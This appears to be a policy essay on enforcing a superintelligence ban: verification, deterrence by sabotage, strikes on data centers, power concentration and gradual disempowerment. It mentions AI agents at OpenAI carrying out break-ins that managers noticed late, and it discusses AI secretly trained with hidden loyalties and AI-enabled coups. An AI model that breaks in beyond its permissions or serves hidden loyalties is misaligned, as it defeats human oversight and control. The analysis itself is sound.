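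In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile forbidden by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Russia denied it, the two governments could not resolve the dispute, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019. Even when inspections give a government good reason to believe that its rival is cheating, it still has to decide how to respond.

The easiest part of verifying an AI agreement would be checking whether anyone is building a large new data center. It would be harder to check what a known data center is doing. The owner may be running a hospital's software or a military program, and inspectors who look closely enough to tell could learn secrets unrelated to the ban. Scher and colleagues accept that verification may leak sensitive information. Governments would probably resist inspection most at military sites, where their rivals would most want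 to look.

A ban on research is the hardest to enforce. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to the forbidden work, so intelligence agencies could track many of them, and some researchers would report violations. But ideas leave much less evidence than buildings, and I.Q. tests and job titles won't identify who has a forbidden idea. The monitoring would also be unpleasant for the researchers, most of whom would have done nothing wrong.

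Verification can deter cheating without being perfect. If inspectors and spies had a 10 percent chance each month of discovering a secret project, they would have a 92 percent chance of catching a two-year project, but only a 27 percent chance of catching a three-month one. Imperfect verification should therefore be a reasonably strong deterrent as long as building superintelligence requires a long effort by many people with many chips. It becomes a weaker deterrent as projects get smaller and shorter, which is a good argument for starting early.

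### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang don't think states need to agree on a ban. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they expect rivals to restrain each other by threatening to wreck any project that goes too far. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer.

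Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a government would fear two things if a rival were close to superintelligence. The rival might lose control of the system, which would endanger everybody, or it might keep control and use the system to dominate everyone else. Both possibilities would give other states a strong reason to stop the project, and the paper argues that they could. They might secretly corrupt a training run, attack a data center's computers or, at the extreme, bomb the building. A government that expects this has little to gain from trying to build superintelligence first.

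Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to keep such a standoff stable by making clear in advance which actions would provoke which responses. They also want governments to build data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and to let rivals see more of what happens inside. Countries would continue to develop and use AI while keeping chips away from terrorists. The proposal forbids only an attempt at dominance and leaves each government to judge when one has begun, so it isn't a ban on AI.

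MAIM is attractive because it needs neither trust nor a treaty. It can also work without sabotage being certain. In the two-developer example with D at 3, a developer that broke a joint pause got 7 instead of 4. If sabotage would leave it with nothing, a 43 percent chance of sabotage would be enough to remove the incentive to break the pause.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) is sympathetic to deterrence but argues that it would probably slow AI down without halting it for good, and that sabotage could lead to a wider military conflict. Developers would also protect themselves against hackers and saboteurs. If they became good enough at this, the only threat left would be a missile attack, and governments would have to choose between a small response that didn't work and a large one that might start a war.

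It may also be hard to know when to act. A nuclear explosion is easy to recognise, but a government could easily mistake an ordinary large training run for a bid to take over the world, or mistake such a bid for an ordinary run. Hendrycks and colleagues list setting thresholds for action and watching rival projects among the problems that have no tidy technical solution.

*Superintelligence Strategy* also claims that MAIM already describes the situation between the AI powers. The evidence from 2026 is against this. Bessent said publicly that American laboratories had to stay ahead, and he would be unlikely to say so if he thought a large enough lead would invite an attack.

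### The use of force against weapons programs

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who are also at MIRI, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence made with anything like current methods would kill everyone. They want an international ban, and they think its members should be ready to destroy a data center that violates it if warnings and diplomacy fail, even if the data center belongs to a nuclear-armed state. In a 2023 essay for *Time*, Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He meant states enforcing an agreement, and he has rejected violence by individuals.

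Whether this makes sense depends heavily on how likely disaster is. Let p be the chance that the project would kill all 8 billion people if nobody interfered, s the chance that a strike would prevent this, and q the chance that the strike would start a nuclear war that killed W billion people. The strike saves lives on average if:

q < 8 × s × p ÷ W

Suppose a strike has an even chance of working and a nuclear war would kill 2 billion people. The limit on q, the risk of war, is then twice p, the probability of disaster. Someone who puts p at 90 percent should favour the strike even if it made nuclear war certain. Someone who puts p at 10 percent could accept up to a 20 percent risk of war, and at 1 percent the limit falls to 2 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain of disaster, so their conclusion follows, but few governments share that premise.

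The calculation also assumes that the target is breaking the ban. Such suspicions can be wrong, as in 2003, when the United States invaded Iraq over weapons programs that Iraq no longer had. If only one suspicion in four were correct, each of these limits would fall to a quarter of its value.

History offers some evidence on whether strikes work. In June 1981 Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started running. Iraq was already at war with Iran and didn't retaliate, and the UN Security Council unanimously condemned Israel. Supporters of the strike say it may have kept Saddam Hussein from having a bomb when he invaded Kuwait in 1990. But the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi sources, argued in 2011 that the strike pushed him into a much larger secret program. Before the strike, French engineers and international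 inspectors could at least watch the reactor. The secret program employed thousands of people, and outsiders learned its full size only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

Syria is a better example for those who favour force. In 2007, Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was secretly building, and Syria never rebuilt it.

Other states have used both bargaining and bombing to limit Iran's nuclear program. Under a 2015 agreement, Iran shipped out about 98 percent of its enriched uranium, and inspectors were still confirming that it kept to the limits when Trump abandoned the deal in 2018. Iran later enriched uranium to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. In June 2025, Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, scientists and military commanders, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites, including one under a mountain. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar before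 a ceasefire ended the fighting after 12 days.

The Pentagon thought the strikes had delayed Iran's program by up to two years, though American intelligence analysts estimated only months in an early assessment. Much as at Osirak, the attackers destroyed equipment but lost information about the program. Iran stopped cooperating with inspectors, who could no longer verify what had happened to some 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

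No country bombed North Korea to stop it from building nuclear weapons. In 1994 the Clinton administration planned a strike on its main nuclear site, but North Korean artillery could have hit Seoul, the South Korean capital, and the administration negotiated instead. The deal froze North Korea's plutonium production for about eight years. After the deal broke down, North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, and it has since built several dozen despite some of the heaviest sanctions in the world. Those sanctions were never complete, because China didn't want its neighbour to collapse.

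In all these cases, governments used force only when they didn't expect severe retaliation. The United States also considered attacking China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, as Hendrycks and colleagues mention, but let the program continue. China now has hundreds of nuclear warheads, so force is a plausible way to stop a small country's data center but not one in China or the United States.

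If one of the two powers broke the ban, the other could realistically only impose sanctions, try sabotage or start racing again. The threat to race again could still deter cheating, because the cheat would lose whatever it had gained from the ban, but only if the other side would detect the violation in time. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes 29 days on 100,000 chips, while sanctions on Iran took years to bring it to an agreement.

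A strike on a data center could destroy billions of dollars' worth of chips and end a training run immediately, but it would not destroy what the researchers had learned or any copy of the model held elsewhere. Like the strikes on Iran, it would mainly cause a delay, which would be longer if the attacker also controlled the supply of new chips.

### What other states could add or block

Enforcing a ban outside the United States and China matters less at the start than it would later. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped and nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, a third country might catch up in a couple of years. That would be long enough to build a wider coalition if the two powers began immediately.

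They expect nearly all countries to follow if the United States and China lead together. This is plausible for small states that trade heavily with both. The coalition could offer members security and access to AI for permitted uses, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty offered civilian nuclear technology. It could also cut off trade with countries that refused to join, as the Montreal Protocol did. A country with no chance of building superintelligence would give up little by promising not to build it.

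Russia, France and Britain have more power to obstruct because, like the United States and China, they can veto decisions of the UN Security Council. If none of them objected, the council could act quickly. In 2004 it ordered every UN member to pass laws against terrorists acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, without waiting for each country to sign a treaty. If Russia used its veto, the coalition would have to impose sanctions on its own authority, and other countries could more easily ignore them.

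Countries that make chips or chipmaking machines could do the most to help, and some of them could slow both the United States and China without either's consent. But the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea all rely on the United States for protection, so they are unlikely to try. They are more likely to resist when Washington asks them for tighter export controls. Elbalad News (2026), relaying the South China Morning Post, reports that the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, opposes an American bill that would tighten limits on sales of chipmaking equipment to China. He said export controls were for the Netherlands to decide. After he met his Chinese counterpart in Beijing, the two governments issued a joint statement supporting a role for the UN in governing military AI.

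Countries that host data centers have a different kind of influence, because a ban's inspectors would need their permission to enter. The American chip rule of November 2026 exempts American companies' own data centers in countries such as Malaysia. An international ban could not include that exemption, because China would not accept it. Inspectors would need to enter American-owned data centers in Malaysia on the same terms as Chinese ones.

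Smaller states could also supply inspectors whom both sides find easier to accept. Chinese officials may never let American inspectors roam through a military data center, and American officials would be just as reluctant to admit Chinese ones. A mixed team from countries such as Switzerland, Singapore and Brazil would be less threatening if it reported only whether a rule had been broken. The International Atomic Energy Agency already recruits its inspectors from many countries, and a state can refuse individual inspectors it distrusts. But neutral experts would need years of training, since most people who now understand large AI systems work for the companies they would have to inspect.

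## How advanced AI could shift power

A ban on superintelligence would take years to set up, because governments would have to staff a regulator, register chips and train inspectors whom rival governments would accept. Courts, police and elected officials would have to keep their current power over AI companies during those years, and some researchers doubt they will.

Paul Christiano gave the most urgent warning in November 2026. He led safety work at the US government's main AI agency until that year, and he sits on the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, which can halt a model's release. thezvi (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year if nobody slows down. In lectures that Christiano and Wiblin (2026) published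 as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he says developers should probably slow down now, because they don't yet have the security and risk management to stop safely later. If superintelligence did arrive within a year, a new department that took a year to open, as the American consumer bureau did, might open too late.

Other forecasts give much later dates. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave an even chance that AI could do every human task by 2047. In the same survey, the date was 2116 when the question was about occupations instead of tasks. Two similar questions produced answers almost 70 years apart, which suggests that neither date is much use for planning.

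### People who can refuse

On 13 March 1920, soldiers who opposed Germany's new republic occupied Berlin and installed an official named Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. The army's commanders would not fight them, but senior civil servants ignored Kapp's orders and the central bank refused to give him money. A general strike stopped the trains and cut off much of the city's water and electricity, and Kapp gave up after four days.

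Rulers have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and those people could refuse. 80,000 Hours argues that AI could end this dependence. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million to operate. If AI could do most of that work, a small group would need fewer people to accept its plans. Wolfgang Kapp's 1920 coup in Germany failed after civil servants refused to cooperate and workers went on strike, but a coup leader with advanced AI could have software run the ministries and power stations.

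Armies are the most worrying example. A president might have military AI systems built to obey him personally instead of the law, or a developer might secretly train them to serve its own leaders. Mature democracies have almost never had coups, but that record comes from human armies, in which many soldiers would have refused to take part.

Power could also shift without violence. Governments have a selfish reason to keep citizens healthy and educated, since citizens do the work and pay the taxes. That reason would weaken if AI companies paid most of the taxes. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar imagines an America that still holds elections. The candidate who promises the most generous handouts wins, and voters are content because they are getting richer, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. This would fit Lukes's third dimension of power, because the voters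 would have no grievance.

Hadshar also gives reasons why power might stay spread out. Competition could give ordinary people access to models nearly as good as the best, slower developers might catch up with the leader, and citizens could use AI to scrutinise their governments. The argument about refusal also holds only if AI can replace almost everyone whose cooperation a coup needs. If AI could replace clerks but not soldiers and electricians, plenty of people could still stop a coup by refusing to cooperate.

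### Who might end up in control

*Paths to extreme power concentration*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) for Forethought's newsletter, estimates about a 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future. This assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that researchers solve alignment. If there is only an even chance that both happen, the estimate falls to about 12 percent.

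More than half of the 23 percent involves a head of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and an elected leader teaming up with a leading AI company. Company leaders acting without a government account for only about 8 percentage points, mainly because a company's own government could see it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

These figures are one person's judgment. They come partly from a simple model, but its inputs were also gut estimates, and nonplus says the ranges are wide. Hadshar reports that experts disagree even about whether coups, wealth or public confusion would matter most.

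The ranking of the routes is more useful than the percentages, and it poses a problem for anyone who wants a ban. Heads of government are the most able to enforce a ban, but they also appear in most of the outcomes that nonplus fears. A president who shut down every private laboratory but kept a government project running would have enforced most of a ban and also created the danger.

### Whether a company could overpower a state

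Ajeya Cotra takes the threat from companies more seriously in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026). The leading American developers have been within a few months of one another for the past couple of years. Cotra argues that such a small lead could become enormous once AI does most AI research. If research went ten times faster, a three-month lead would be worth two and a half years of progress at today's pace.

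She also expects people to need AI for protection against AI. Developers already use it to find and repair flaws in software before hackers exploit them, and auditors and police may come to need it too. If one company's systems were far better than all others, no other systems could protect people from them. The police and the armed forces would then rely on the company they were supposed to restrain. The company might instead keep its best system to itself and use it to design new weapons.

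A reader, Linch, replied that the government would probably nationalise AI companies first, at least in part, and that the president's officials would then control how developers trained and released their models. This seems more likely than a company defeating the US armed forces, since the police can reach a company's data centers and staff. But officials would have to notice the danger in time, and OpenAI's own managers were slow to notice their agents' break-ins in 2026. A government that relied on such a company for information could easily be slower.

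Nationalisation wouldn't spread power out either. It would move control from a chief executive to a president, which is closer to the outcomes nonplus considers more likely.

Cotra suggests two laws. One would require companies to sell any model they use internally, so that none could keep a secret lead. The other would require them to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, and to have internal controls that stop a chief executive from secretly changing this. An outside body would check compliance with both. The first law would put the most capable systems on the market, which makes sense if the main danger is one company's monopoly but not if the systems are dangerous in anyone's hands. Another reader asked whether it would be simpler to prevent AI from reaching that point, which is the case for a ban.

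### How people could lose control to nobody

People might also lose power without any person gaining it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call this possibility gradual disempowerment, in a paper of that name. They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well because they needed people to work, pay taxes, fight, buy things and vote. The process could run like this:

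1. AI becomes cheaper or better than people at one job after another, including management and government.
2. A company or ministry that keeps using people falls behind those that don't, so its leaders feel pressure to replace them.
3. As people earn less and do less of the work, companies and governments have less reason to consider what they want.
4. Companies that profit from the change use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the change harder to resist.

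This could happen without anyone planning it or AI systems conspiring. In this version of Dafoe's argument about competition, competition eliminates human participation. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could become effectively permanent.

Oil-rich countries offer some evidence of how governments treat citizens whose taxes they hardly need. The government of Saudi Arabia gets much of its money from oil and doesn't let its citizens vote it out. Norway also became rich from oil and remained one of the world's most democratic countries, but it had strong democratic institutions before it found any. This suggests that a government can go on serving such citizens if they have enough political power at the start. The comparison with advanced AI is incomplete, though, because Norway still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and serve in its army.

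Gradual disempowerment could be even worse for a ban than a dictatorship. A dictator who feared superintelligence could order his own country's developers to stop. If competitive pressure determined what governments did, a leader who gave that order might lose tax revenue, military strength and office, and a successor would reverse it.

Some people in the industry now warn against drifting in this direction. Alexandr Wang of Meta, who helped write the sabotage strategy, wrote in November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. He thinks a good outcome is possible but would probably require the whole industry to change course. Meta could start on its own, but by the logic of the two-developer example it has little reason to.

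### What governments could lose for good

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett asks which developments could leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they later wanted to. He describes 15 developments in four groups and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | | Governments lose track of existing chips; they lose track of new ones | Monitoring of chips becomes unreliable |
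| Limits on training | Training methods keep improving; researchers discover new kinds of AI, or dangerous abilities come from running models for longer | Developers can train across many small sites; restrictions on research fail | |
| Dangerous models | Someone builds one; someone releases one; someone releases one that can operate without people | | |
| Politics | | Society comes to depend on AI; power spreads among more states, or war breaks out | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; nobody deters violations |

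The five developments that Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse all involve knowledge or software. A government can seize chips, but it can't make researchers forget a better training method. It also couldn't easily prove that a dangerous model was gone, because ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines, and Barnett says nobody has worked out how to show a rival government that none survives.

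His definition of a dangerous model covers both a system that could cause a catastrophe and one that could do enough AI research to help build such a system. Governments might therefore lose their best chance to act when companies automate their own research, which several are trying to do, rather than when someone builds superintelligence.

The political developments matter even though a new government could reverse many of them, because something irreversible could happen first. If the United States and China refused inspections for three years and then agreed to them, the agreement couldn't undo the discoveries companies had made or the models they had built during those years.

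Barnett based these ratings on judgment, and some are open to question. Continued progress in training methods makes a ban harder to enforce each year, but it doesn't make enforcement impossible on any one day. He says the developments have no clear points of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or can predict exactly what a model will be able to do before it is trained.

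He therefore wants governments to take cheap steps before they decide whether they need a ban. They would keep records of chips, limit the spread of chipmaking equipment, require companies to report their models' abilities, protect whistleblowers, and exchange information with rival states. A government that never wanted a ban could still use most of these measures to catch smugglers or investigate accidents.

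One of his suggestions is to restrict small buyers' purchases of AI chips and encourage them to rent computing power from large cloud companies. Officials could find the chips more easily, but Amazon, Microsoft and Google would gain more power over who can use AI. A policy that makes a ban easier to enforce can concentrate power even if nobody ever adopts the ban.

### Whether the enforcer would become too powerful

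In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will probably spread through society over decades, as electricity did, and that people can stay in control of it. They oppose nonproliferation, the policy of keeping powerful AI in a few hands, because it needs intrusive enforcement, concentrates power and makes everyone depend on a few developers who may fail.

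They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to prevent, limit and recover from harm, whoever causes it. For example, a hospital that repairs its software quickly and can work on paper for a week is safer from hackers, no matter which AI model they use. This approach doesn't require anyone to know what every laboratory is doing.

In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), the technologist Ramez Naam makes a similar argument. He favours wide access to AI, which he thinks helps people defend their own systems. He also thinks competition among many developers, including those who let anyone download their models, makes a monopoly less likely. He considers concentrated power the greatest risk and thinks proposals for tight control would add to it. He says he would reconsider if he believed that an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction.

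That exception is the main point of disagreement. Resilience works well against harms that a society can survive and learn from, such as fraud or a power cut. But if a single system killed everyone, nobody would be left to recover. So people who agree about the dangers of government power can still disagree about a ban because they disagree about superintelligence.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, a page on their book's website, that governments already have the power to ban dangerous technologies, and that adding an AI ban wouldn't lead to totalitarianism any more than nuclear arms treaties did. They want the ban to cover governments too, so that it wouldn't transfer superintelligence from companies to the state. They also argue that a ban would be less intrusive now than later, because developing advanced AI still requires large numbers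 of specialized chips. If people could one day develop it on a laptop, enforcement would reach much further into private life.

The second of these points is the strongest. An official who can forbid a machine but can't build it has much less power than one who controls the only copy. The comparison with nuclear weapons is less reassuring, because although the United States stayed a democracy, its officials abused their control over research. From 1946 the government kept much of its nuclear research secret and watched some of its scientists closely. In 1954 it withdrew the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the first bombs, partly because he had opposed building the hydrogen bomb. The government cancelled that decision in 2022, long after his death, saying the process had been flawed.

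A ban on superintelligence could invite the same abuse. Under MIRI's draft agreement, for example, intelligence agencies might watch thousands of researchers. Such powers can outlast the reason for them. A government could use records of who runs large AI systems against its critics, and the existing models that the agreement permits would help the government read those critics' messages.

A ban that held would prevent anyone from using superintelligence to take over. People who fear concentrated power therefore have to compare that risk with the risk that the ban's enforcer becomes a lasting tyranny. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that superintelligence will lead to permanent rule by a few people, and that a ban would cut this to 4 percent but add a 3 percent chance of tyranny by the enforcer. On these invented numbers, the ban lowers the total risk from 10 percent to about 7 percent,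 so it is worthwhile even without counting any chance of extinction. If the enforcer added 8 percent instead, the ban would raise the total to about 12 percent.

The second number depends heavily on who enforces the ban. Waiting could also be a mistake in either case, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and a government that has made itself impossible to remove won't give its powers back.

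### Dividing the enforcer's power

Several proposals are meant to keep any single person or office from controlling the most capable AI. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) identifies the main dangers as AI systems loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties, and abilities that only a few people can use. It recommends setting rules for the legitimate use of AI, enforcing them with technical measures, and giving several groups enough power to stop a coup.

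In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) treat some AI systems as a fourth centre of power, alongside people, the state and businesses. They want each to check the others, much as the branches of a federal government do. They claim that AI already makes decisions that used to require an institution, not that it is conscious. Their plan assumes a liberal democracy with a market economy, so it offers less help with China, whose cooperation a ban would need.

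Dario Amodei has suggested dividing power between countries. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* quotes him telling CBS that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could. He would accept some kind of joint oversight by a group of elected governments, though he thought it would take years to arrange. The article objects that any democratic process should begin with whether to build the technology, and that Amodei has already decided that for everyone else. The objection is fair, but the same joint body could enforce a ban if voters in those countries chose one.

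Dividing power reduces the risk of abuse only if the people who share it are independent. Suppose five members oversee a ban's inspectors, and each has a 10 percent chance of wanting to misuse them. If any member could act alone, there would be a 41 percent chance that at least one wanted to. If three had to agree, the chance of abuse would fall to about 1 percent. But if one president had appointed all five, they might all want to misuse the inspectors in the same circumstances, and the chance could be close to 10 percent.

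Requiring agreement also makes an enforcer slow. By Tsebelis's reasoning, five members with vetoes might argue for months, while a developer with enough chips could finish a large training run in weeks. A ban could deal with this by varying how many members must agree to each kind of decision. One member might be able to stop a suspicious run for 30 days, while closing a laboratory might require three, and exempting anyone, including a member's own government, might require all five. A member could still use a temporary stop to harass a company, but a month's unjustified delay would do much less harm than a secret exemption for one of the governments.
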